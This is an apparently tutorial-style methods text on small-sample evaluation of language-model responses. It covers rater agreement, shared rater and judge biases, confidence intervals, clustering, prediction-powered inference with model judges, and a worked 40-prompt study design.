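Han and colleagues asked for broader judgements in their study of interview interpretations. Three of their four trained evaluators rated each of the 60 interpretations. The ICC for a single evaluator was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence, so roughly half of the variation in one evaluator's scores did not reflect differences the evaluators agreed on. These results are only loosely comparable with those from *MOREBENCH* because the tasks and measures differ.

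*MOREBENCH* then randomly chose one of the two experts' labels as the correct ones for testing model judges, so even a perfect judge would have lost marks where the experts disagreed. The kappa of 0.75 also measures only the experts' agreement on whether a response met a criterion. Two experts can agree that a response mentions the funding without agreeing that a good response must mention it.

Raters can agree more easily on a broad quality when they are asked to mark their evidence. Rose and Klonis (2020), in *A Line Matching Method for Reliable Higher-Order Theme Identification*, studied 152 student essays reflecting on internships and research. A group at their university first scored the essays for themes such as a sense of purpose, but agreement stayed very low through several versions of the rubric. They then had pairs of student raters record the line numbers where they found each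 theme, and agreement was much better.

The raters agreed most about themes that come with recognisable words. Of the lines that at least one rater marked for applying classroom learning, both raters marked 50 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for career goals and 23 per cent for life purpose. Rose and Klonis suggest that keywords, such as the names of courses, made the first theme easier to find. Keywords help when they indicate the theme. In moral advice, however, raters who looked for "on the other hand" would find it easily in response B and could agree that the response weighs both sides, whether or not it does.

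Agreement between raters is easier to check when they mark the lines they based their judgments on. If both raters say that response B weighs the considerations and both mark "Both perspectives are valid", the evaluator can see that they counted a stock phrase as weighing.

### What averaging raters achieves

An evaluator can compensate for unreliable raters by averaging several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

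r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.80. Each additional rater adds less, and it takes nine to reach 0.90.

Han and colleagues' results follow the formula. When three evaluators' scores were averaged, reliability was 0.78 for accuracy and 0.74 for the other two scores. These figures may be slightly high, because the study used a form of ICC meant for designs in which the same raters score everything, but its evaluators rotated. When the raters change from item to item, Koo and Li recommend a different form, which generally gives lower values.

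The higher figure applies only if the evaluator uses the average of the raters' scores. If three raters all score a trial set but only one of them scores each remaining response, the team has to report the single-rater figure.

The formula also assumes that the raters are about equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Errors are not independent when raters talk to each other as they work or share a bias.

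### What re-scoring shows

When agreement is low, evaluators often send the raters back to the definitions. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues did this in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how five models answer questions that leave out necessary information. Two raters labelled the wording of answers as hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"), and plain statements counted as qualified by default. The raters' kappa on 359 responses was 0.498. After they re-read the definitions and scored the responses again, kappa rose to 1.0.

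The second result shows that the two raters could apply the labels identically. They may have overlooked the rule about plain statements the first time, in which case re-reading corrected a mistake. But a kappa of 1.0 on the same responses doesn't show how well the definitions would work for new raters or new responses. The raters may have remembered difficult cases, or settled on a shared habit for doubtful ones. Sadi and colleagues kept no record of how the disagreements were resolved, so nobody can check whether the changed labels were better.

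Discussion between raters can make scores worse while raising agreement. Suppose one rater correctly says that response B doesn't weigh anything, but a more senior colleague says it does because it has a heading about weighing both sides. If the first rater defers, they will agree perfectly but both be wrong.

An evaluator who revises the instructions should therefore test them on fresh responses, with the raters working separately. The report should give the agreement before and after the revision, as Sadi and colleagues did, and a reason for each changed label. The agreement before the revision better indicates how someone with only the written definitions would score.

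### Two raters can agree and both be wrong

Sadi and colleagues also found a shared error in their own data. Two raters labelled answers as correct, incorrect or abstained, and they agreed on 92.5 per cent of the 120 responses that both scored, with a kappa of 0.85. Under the rubric, a response that only asked for the missing information counted as an abstention, but both raters labelled all 19 such responses among the 120 as incorrect.

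Those 19 shared errors counted as agreement. The raters gave the same label to 111 responses, so they agreed on the correct label for at most 92 of the 120, or 77 per cent. After an AI-assisted review of the whole dataset, Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 responses as abstentions. Kappa had not revealed the problem because it compares the raters' labels with each other, not with the rubric.

A preference for long responses can have the same effect. Suppose 20 responses are long, 20 are short, and half of each group is well reasoned. If two raters pass every long response and fail every short one, they always agree, so their kappa is 1. But each rater is right about only 20 of the 40 responses, which is no better than tossing a coin.

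More raters won't solve the problem if they share the bias. Suppose that half of the variance in one rater's scores comes from individual error, a quarter from depth of reasoning, and a quarter from a shared preference for length. If length and depth are unrelated, averaging the raters' scores has the following effect.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
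| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reliability approaches 1 because the raters' individual errors cancel out, but their preference for length remains, so the correlation with depth never exceeds 0.71. An evaluator who saw only the second column would think the scores were becoming almost perfect.

To detect a shared bias, the evaluator needs responses whose quality is already known, such as the padded copies used to test for length bias. The evaluator can also check a sample of the labels the raters agreed on against the rubric. Reviewing only the disagreements, as many teams do, would have missed all 19 errors that Sadi and colleagues' raters shared.

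### Model judges that repeat their mistakes

A model judge can be more consistent than any person and still be biased. Norman and colleagues had judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with itself. They also counted how often the verdict changed when the two responses swapped places. The table shows four of the judges. MT-Bench has human preferences between responses, and JudgeBench has pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

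| Judge | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench (%) | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench (%) | Kappa with correct labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9 | 36.7 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2 | 21.9 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.88 |

Qwen agreed with itself almost perfectly, but on JudgeBench more than a third of its verdicts depended on which response came first. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least consistent of the four judges but agreed best with the correct labels. The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output and so makes high consistency easy to achieve. Norman and colleagues cite research in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as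 70 per cent at temperature 1.

Norman and colleagues also report a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, measured as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first response won. Changed verdicts alone can't explain values this high. If 18.9 per cent of verdicts change when the responses are swapped, the first response's share can be at most about 0.595, a bias of 0.095. Declared ties may account for the rest, since they lower the share of wins even for a judge that treats both positions equally. The percentage of changed verdicts is therefore easier to interpret.

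Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9 per cent of the time on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. But if the three possible verdicts (first response better, second better or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 84.9 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. When calculating the percentage, they left out comparisons that people had called ties, but they apparently included them when calculating kappa. Much of the gap probably comes from those ties, so an evaluator should calculate both figures on the same comparisons.

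Agreement with people's preferences also poorly predicted whether a judge could recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, 0.45 and 0.46, but on JudgeBench they scored 0.31 and 0.61. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge against both people's preferences and known correct answers. For depth of reasoning, the second test could use arguments from which a person has removed a necessary step.

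### Right on average, wrong about a response

A judge's errors on single responses may partly cancel out when the evaluator averages the scores for each model. Han and colleagues compared the average scores that people and a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave to five models. The rank correlation was 0.60, which chance could easily produce with so few models (p = 0.28). People and the judge agreed on the two worst models but not on the best. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten. Also, one of the two worst models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often broke off mid-sentence, a defect that is easy to notice.

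Han and colleagues conclude that such a judge can help eliminate weak models but shouldn't make the final choice. Five models are too few to justify even using it to eliminate weak ones.

The judge was much less useful for single responses. It gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people also rated, so that score hardly distinguished them. Its faithfulness scores varied more, but they followed the literal wording. When a speaker said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that she was astonished. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2 for adding something the speaker had not stated. When someone said only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model described a speaker with extensive experience as an educator. People gave that interpretation an average of 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

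Han and colleagues selected these examples because the gaps were among the largest, so the examples illustrate the judge's errors but don't show how common those errors are. They report a correlation of 0.60 for models but don't give one for single responses. Averaging can't remove a judge's preference for literal readings, so a model that regularly drew sound inferences from what speakers implied could lose marks on all 712 excerpts.

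### When one impression decides every score

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response influences the scores for separate qualities. A rater who likes response B's warm tone may give it a 4 each for argument, moral reasoning and recognising tension. All three scores then reflect the same judgement. If other raters like the tone too, agreement will be high on all three qualities.

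The judge in Han and colleagues' study may have shown a halo effect, with well-formed sentences raising its scores for both correctness and faithfulness. Across the five models, its correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of coherence, but only 0.21 with their ratings of accuracy. Its correctness and faithfulness scores also ranked the models in the same order. But these two qualities overlap in this task, and five models are too few to rule out other explanations.

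The human evaluators seem to have distinguished better between the qualities. They gave Llama 4 Scout the highest average score for coherence, 4.86, although it tied for the lowest on accuracy, with 3.25.

Evaluators can look for a halo effect by comparing two correlations. One is between a single rater's scores for two different qualities, such as argument and tension. The other is between two raters' scores for the same quality. If the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.5, a rater's score for tension depends more on that rater's overall view of the response than on tension that another rater can also see. A response that is good in one way may also be good in others, so a high first correlation doesn't prove a halo effect.

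The evaluator can get clearer evidence by adding spelling mistakes to response A without changing its meaning, then giving the two versions to different raters. The score for clear language should fall. If the scores for moral reasoning and tension also fall, the raters are letting the language influence those scores.

Raters can reduce the effect by scoring every response on one quality before moving to the next quality, and by reordering the responses each time. They should still see all the definitions at the start, because seeing similar qualities side by side may help people distinguish them, as it seemed to help GPT-4o in Karvetski and colleagues' study.

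### Disagreement that isn't error

All four measures count every difference between raters as a failure to agree, but on moral questions some differences are legitimate. A rater who thinks promises bind whatever the consequences will reject response A's argument, while another may accept it. Both can understand the argument equally well and still give it different scores.

Averaging hides disagreement between raters. If five raters give response A a 5 and five give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had thought it mediocre, though none of the divided raters would agree with that score. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula would mean treating their division as noise and adding raters, which would only make the estimate of the midpoint between two moral views more precise. Evaluators should report how many raters gave each score, especially when the scores form two clusters.

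Raters disagree less when the rubric asks separately whether the response gives a reason, drawn from the case, for putting one consideration above another, and whether the rater finds that reason convincing. Raters with opposite moral views can both answer yes to the first question for response A, but the evaluator should expect them to differ on the second. *MOREBENCH*'s rubrics come close to this separation, since strong answers to the same dilemmas scored about equally whichever conclusion they defended.

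The evaluator can have raters score some responses again several weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores, to distinguish conviction from carelessness. If a rater gives response A a 1 both times and each time writes that the promise should have decided the matter, the objection is stable. A change from 1 to 4 without a new reason is noise.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. About 83 per cent of *MOREBENCH*'s experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so a kappa of 0.75 between two of them doesn't show that readers with other backgrounds would agree as closely. An evaluator could raise agreement further by recruiting only people who think promises always bind, but would then be using one side of a moral dispute as the standard for good reasoning.

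## How much can a few dozen ratings establish?

Careful, unbiased raters can still reach the wrong conclusion about a model if the 20 prompts they work with happen to suit it. Another 20 prompts would have given a somewhat different result, so the evaluator has to estimate how different it might have been. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16 per cent of more than 400 papers on benchmarks report any statistics.

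### What 20 pairs can show

Suppose raters compare two models' responses to 20 prompts and prefer the first model's in 14. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of true preferences that fit this result. For an observed share *p* in *n* comparisons, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* at 1.96, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way contain the share that raters would prefer given unlimited prompts.

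| Pairs won | Share (%) | 95% Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70 | 48 to 85 |
| 15 of 20 | 75 | 53 to 89 |
| 16 of 20 | 80 | 58 to 92 |
| 24 of 40 | 60 | 45 to 74 |
| 27 of 40 | 67.5 | 52 to 80 |

If the first model wins 14 of 20 comparisons, raters may have no preference, because the confidence interval for its win rate includes 50 per cent. Winning 16 shows that raters favour it, but not whether they do so slightly or overwhelmingly.

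An evaluator can work out beforehand how many pairs a comparison needs. Power is the chance that the comparison will detect a preference that really exists. For a true preference *p* and 80 per cent power, the number of pairs is approximately:

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

Detecting a true preference of 80 per cent takes about 20 pairs, compared with 47 for 70 per cent, 194 for 60 per cent and 783 for 55 per cent. A few dozen pairs are therefore enough to detect a large difference between models, but usually not a small one.

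Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 20 pairs, a model has to win at least 15 before the interval excludes 50 per cent. If raters' true preference for the model is 60 per cent, it will win that many only about 13 per cent of the time, and each time its observed share will be at least 15 points too high. An evaluator who reports only the clear results will therefore overstate the preference.

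A failure rate needs an interval even when no failures were observed. If 14 per cent of a model's responses had a certain fault, a set of 20 would contain no example about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. So a fault that never appears in 20 responses could still affect 14 per cent of the model's responses overall. This upper limit falls to 7 per cent with 40 responses and to 1 per cent with about 300.

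### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for evaluations with many questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the central limit theorem on smaller evaluations. They simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true pass rate and counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time, a modest shortfall that grows as the sample shrinks.

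With 20 responses, the formula can give absurd results. If a model passes all 20, the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies certainty. If it passes 17, the upper limit is above 100 per cent. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84 to 100 per cent.

The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. It draws new samples at random from the data and recalculates the result each time, so if all 20 responses passed, every new sample will also consist of passes. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and Arawjo warns against them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

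Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which starts from the assumption that every pass rate is equally likely. For 14 wins in 20, the two intervals are almost the same. The Bayesian calculation also gives a 96 per cent probability that raters prefer the first model more than half the time. This sounds stronger than an interval that includes 50 per cent because it counts error in one direction only. It also depends on the starting assumption.

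When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should analyse the difference between their scores on each prompt. Some prompts are hard for both models, and taking the difference removes that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. For scores on a scale, Arawjo's free program evalstats chooses a method to suit the type and amount of data. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

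### Agreement figures need intervals too

Evaluators often measure agreement on an even smaller sample than the one they go on to rate. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems for simultaneous interpreting with 26 human interpreters. Before the main scoring, two expert raters independently scored five of the human performances. Their intraclass correlation for the quality of the Chinese was high, at 0.926, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.270 to 0.992. For accuracy of meaning, the correlation was 0.970, with an interval from 0.741 to 0.997.

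Following Koo and Li's advice to judge reliability by the confidence interval, Ding describes agreement on language quality as anywhere from poor to excellent. The two raters then scored the remaining performances together, discussing disagreements and agreeing on one score for each. They therefore produced no further independent ratings that could have narrowed the intervals.

Forty responses still leave much uncertainty. In the earlier example where two raters agreed on 36 of 40 responses and mostly said yes, kappa was 0.44, with an approximate interval of 0 to 0.9. When the labels were evenly split, kappa was 0.80, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1. The first interval is much wider because it depends on the few responses that either rater rejected.

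### When 216 responses come from 12 prompts

The calculations so far assume that each rating adds independent information. The 216 responses in Baluta's study of Claude in six languages came from only 12 prompts, each put to the model three times in each language. If one prompt draws unusually long French responses, it will probably do so all three times. One expert made all the qualitative assessments, so her habits of judgement also affect all of them.

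Statisticians call responses to the same prompt a cluster. If each of the clusters contains *m* responses and the scores within a cluster correlate at *r*, then *n* responses contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Forty responses from ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 16. If the correlation is 1, they are worth ten.

Using several raters creates the same problem. Three raters who each score the same 40 responses produce 120 ratings, but they have still read only 40 responses. Averaging their scores doesn't show how the model would do on other prompts.

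Rating one response to each prompt has the opposite drawback, because a single response is little evidence of how the model usually handles that prompt. The average over many prompts is still sound, and its interval already accounts for the model's run-to-run variation. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Miller shows how much running each prompt more than once reduces the variance of the average score. If scores are pass or fail and the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator who can rate only 80 responses does better to rate one response to each of 80 prompts than two responses to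 each of 40, which gives a variance a third higher.

Miller's clustered standard error corrects for related questions. Apart from a small adjustment, it amounts to this:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations from the overall mean)²)

Suppose a model's four responses all pass on five prompts and all fail on another five. The overall mean is 0.5, so the deviations from it in each prompt's cluster of four responses sum to +2 or −2. The squares of these ten sums add up to 40, which makes the standard error √40/40, or 0.16. The ordinary formula treats the 40 responses as independent and gives 0.08, half the correct figure.

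The correction can be large. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

A cluster bootstrap can calculate an interval for almost any result, including a kappa or a difference between two models:

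1. Draw prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
2. Take all the responses and ratings for each prompt drawn, and count them twice if the draw picked that prompt twice.
3. Calculate the result for this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results.

Both methods need a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that Miller's correction still gave the wrong coverage with little data. The only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate. A cluster bootstrap on 12 prompts has the same problem as an ordinary bootstrap on 12 responses. With a few dozen ratings, it is easier to avoid clusters by using each prompt once or by reducing the ratings for each prompt to a single number before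 the analysis.

### Many scores and changing rubrics

An evaluator who tests enough qualities will probably find a difference somewhere, even if none exists. Suppose two models are equally good on ten qualities. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Scores for different qualities usually rise and fall together, so the real chance will often be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

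The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Soumik made 20 comparisons to see whether different ways of prompting judges improved their agreement with people, and five had *p*-values below 0.05. His abstract reports that three survived the correction, while a later summary reports two. Going by the *p*-values in the abstract, three is correct, because the third-smallest (0.0009) is below its threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and the fourth (0.004) is above its threshold of 0.05/17, or 0.0029.

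No formula can correct for a rubric that the evaluator changes after seeing the results. Suppose a developer's new model loses because it rarely mentions the other employees in cases like the manager's. The developer might decide this criterion is too specific, delete it and find that the new model wins. The deletion may be reasonable, but the developer would probably not have looked for a fault in the rubric if the new model had won the first time.

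The remedy is to revise the rubric on one set of responses and use another set for the comparison. Arawjo observes that people who build model judges rarely use separate data to adjust the judge and to check it. If a serious fault in the rubric appears only during final scoring, the evaluator can report the results under both versions and explain the change.

### What a close reading of a few responses can do

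Some questions don't require a precise percentage. If a developer claims that a model never urges a user to break a confidence, a single response that urges it refutes the claim. Small samples can also reveal common faults. A fault that affects 10 per cent of responses has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 20. For a fault that affects 5 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent.

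A reader can also discover kinds of difference that no program was written to detect. Baluta identified five patterns by reading. On one prompt with an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to guess the meaning in all three German runs, while in Spanish it chose a meaning without comment. From the word counts, she could tell only that the responses differed in length. She connects the contrast with German and Spanish conversational habits, but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether it would recur with other ambiguous questions.

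Detailed reading can reveal differences that a total score doesn't show. On one of Ding's prepared speeches, the best machine system had an error score close to those of the eight strongest interpreters. But it made four major errors of meaning or logic, compared with their average of 1.2, and no minor omissions, compared with their average of 5.9. The interpreters tended to leave out details, while the machine kept them but sometimes got the meaning wrong. Two responses to a moral dilemma could likewise get equal scores for very different reasons.

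Reading some responses early can improve a rubric before the main scoring begins. Ding added a seventh, lowest band to a six-band scale because some machine output was complete but largely unintelligible, a fault that the original scale for human interpreters didn't cover. Low agreement between raters can also be useful. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave people small samples from tests designed for language software. Two annotators who sorted academic papers into groups agreed no better than chance, which suggests an ambiguous task rather than careless annotators.

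### Extending a few human ratings with a model judge

A model judge can score thousands of responses, but Arawjo found in simulations that running statistical tests on its raw scores produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge and people agree almost perfectly. A likely reason is that a slight bias in a very consistent judge can look like a definite difference between models. In one demonstration, a real judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters, but its raw scores still produced a highly significant but false finding.

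Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses the human ratings to correct the judge. For an average score, *PERRY* (2025) gives the estimate as:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X_j*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y_i* − *f*(*X_i*))

The first term is the judge's average score *f* on *N* responses that no person has rated. The second is the average difference between the human score *Y* and the judge's score on *n* responses that both a person and the judge have rated. Suppose the judge passes 70 per cent of 1,000 responses. On another 40, it passes 65 per cent and people pass 55 per cent. The judge's pass rate on those 40 is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 60 per cent.

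The method gives valid intervals for large samples even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge adds little precision. How much a judge adds depends on the squared correlation between its scores and people's. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) derives a formula for how many human ratings a study needs when a judge scores everything. For example, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores can match the precision of 200 human ratings if the squared correlation is 0.7. The table applies this formula to an evaluator with 40 human ratings.

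| Squared correlation between judge and people | Human ratings that 40 are worth, with 400 judge scores | With unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 108 | 133 |

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). Below 0.2, he considers the judge too poor to use. But 40 ratings can't establish the correlation precisely either. For an observed squared correlation of 0.4, Fisher's transformation, which El Assadi and colleagues use for small samples, gives an interval from 0.16 to 0.62. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk by giving a poor judge less weight in the estimate. However, the weight is hard to estimate from few human ratings, and Arawjo's program applies the correction only if there are at least 15.

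The human-rated responses must also be a random sample of all the responses, or a sample drawn with known probabilities. If people rate only the cases that looked most interesting, the judge's error on those cases may differ from its error on the rest. Each model needs its own correction, because a judge may overrate one model's headings by ten points and another's by two, and a shared correction would leave an eight-point error in the comparison.

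For yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the pass rate *p* using the judge's sensitivity (the share of good responses it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it rejects):

corrected rate = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 70 per cent of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the pass rate corrected for the judge's errors is 60 per cent. But if the specificity was estimated from 15 bad responses, of which the judge rejected nine, the Wilson interval for the specificity is 0.36 to 0.80. Across that range, the corrected pass rate goes from 23 to 71 per cent.

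### When can a judge replace a rater?

Prediction-powered inference keeps people as the standard and never asks whether the judge is as good as they are. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
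2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human ratings cost more, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

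The allowance is 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, so a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. For example, with enough items, a judge could pass if it matches or beats an expert on 75 per cent of them while the expert matches or beats it on 90 per cent.

Even so, none of the study's six models, which date from 2024, passed on MT-Bench's comparisons of conversations or on ratings of summaries when the prompt contained no examples. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, many of them much newer, with a version of the test that doesn't require the same annotators for every item but does need three human labels per item and often about 100 items. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

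Success depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no judge passed it on a dataset about persuasiveness. Agreement among the human labels there was 0.31, and it fell to 0.06 when Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied one of every three labels. A judge that does well on many tasks may therefore fail at assessing arguments.

Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2. The test allows a larger loss of agreement when people disagree more, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Passing shows only that the judge is a fair substitute for these annotators. If the annotators and the judge both favour long responses, that shared preference will help the judge pass.

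### A design for 40 items

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models reasons better when giving moral advice, and can pay people to read responses to 40 prompts. A small team could carry out the following design.

The evaluator first collects at least 60 prompts from different writers or real users, with no two about the same case. Two raters practice on ten of them, chosen at random, to learn the rubric and settle unclear wording, and those results don't count. Another 40, also chosen at random, form the main comparison, and ten more supply the control pairs. Each model answers each of the 40 prompts once, with the same settings and word limit.

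An assistant removes the models' names, puts both responses into the same plain format, and randomises which appears on the left, with each model on the left 20 times. Each rater receives the pairs in a different random order and works separately. For each pair, raters must choose the better-reasoned response and mark the sentences that decided their choice. If they disagree, a third reader who hasn't seen their choices decides. At the end, the raters guess which responses came from the same model, because blinding can fail if a model has a recognisable style. Ding mixed machine and human transcripts under numeric codes but could not rule out that raters recognised some of the weaker machine output.

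The ten control pairs, scattered among the others, each contain a response and a padded copy of it. A rater without length bias should choose the padded copy about five times. Choosing it nine or ten times is strong evidence of bias, but eight could easily be chance, so these controls can detect only a strong preference for length.

Before anyone sees a result, the evaluator writes down and dates the analysis:

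- The main result is the share of the 40 pairs that each model wins, with a Wilson interval.
- Separate scores for argument, moral reasoning and recognition of tension are secondary, and the evaluator corrects them for three tests.
- A response that breaks off mid-sentence stays in the comparison, since users would receive it too.
- The comparison ends at 40 pairs, whatever the result.

The last rule matters because looking at the result after 20 pairs, and continuing only if it is unclear, raises the chance of a false positive by more than half.

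A model has to win at least 27 of the 40 pairs for the interval to exclude 50 per cent. The design will detect a true preference of 70 per cent about 70 per cent of the time, but a true preference of 60 per cent only 21 per cent of the time. A 20–20 split wouldn't show that the models are equal, since the interval would run from 35 to 65 per cent.

The report should give the number of prompts, responses, runs and raters separately, so that nobody mistakes 80 individual choices for 80 independent results. It should also include each rater's count, the number of pairs they disagreed on, kappa with its interval, the results of the control pairs and the guessing test, and the average length of each model's responses. The prompts, responses and rubric should be public if privacy allows. If one model wins 26 of the 40 pairs, the evaluator should report that count with an interval from just under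 50 to 78 per cent. A second study with new prompts could give a firmer answer.
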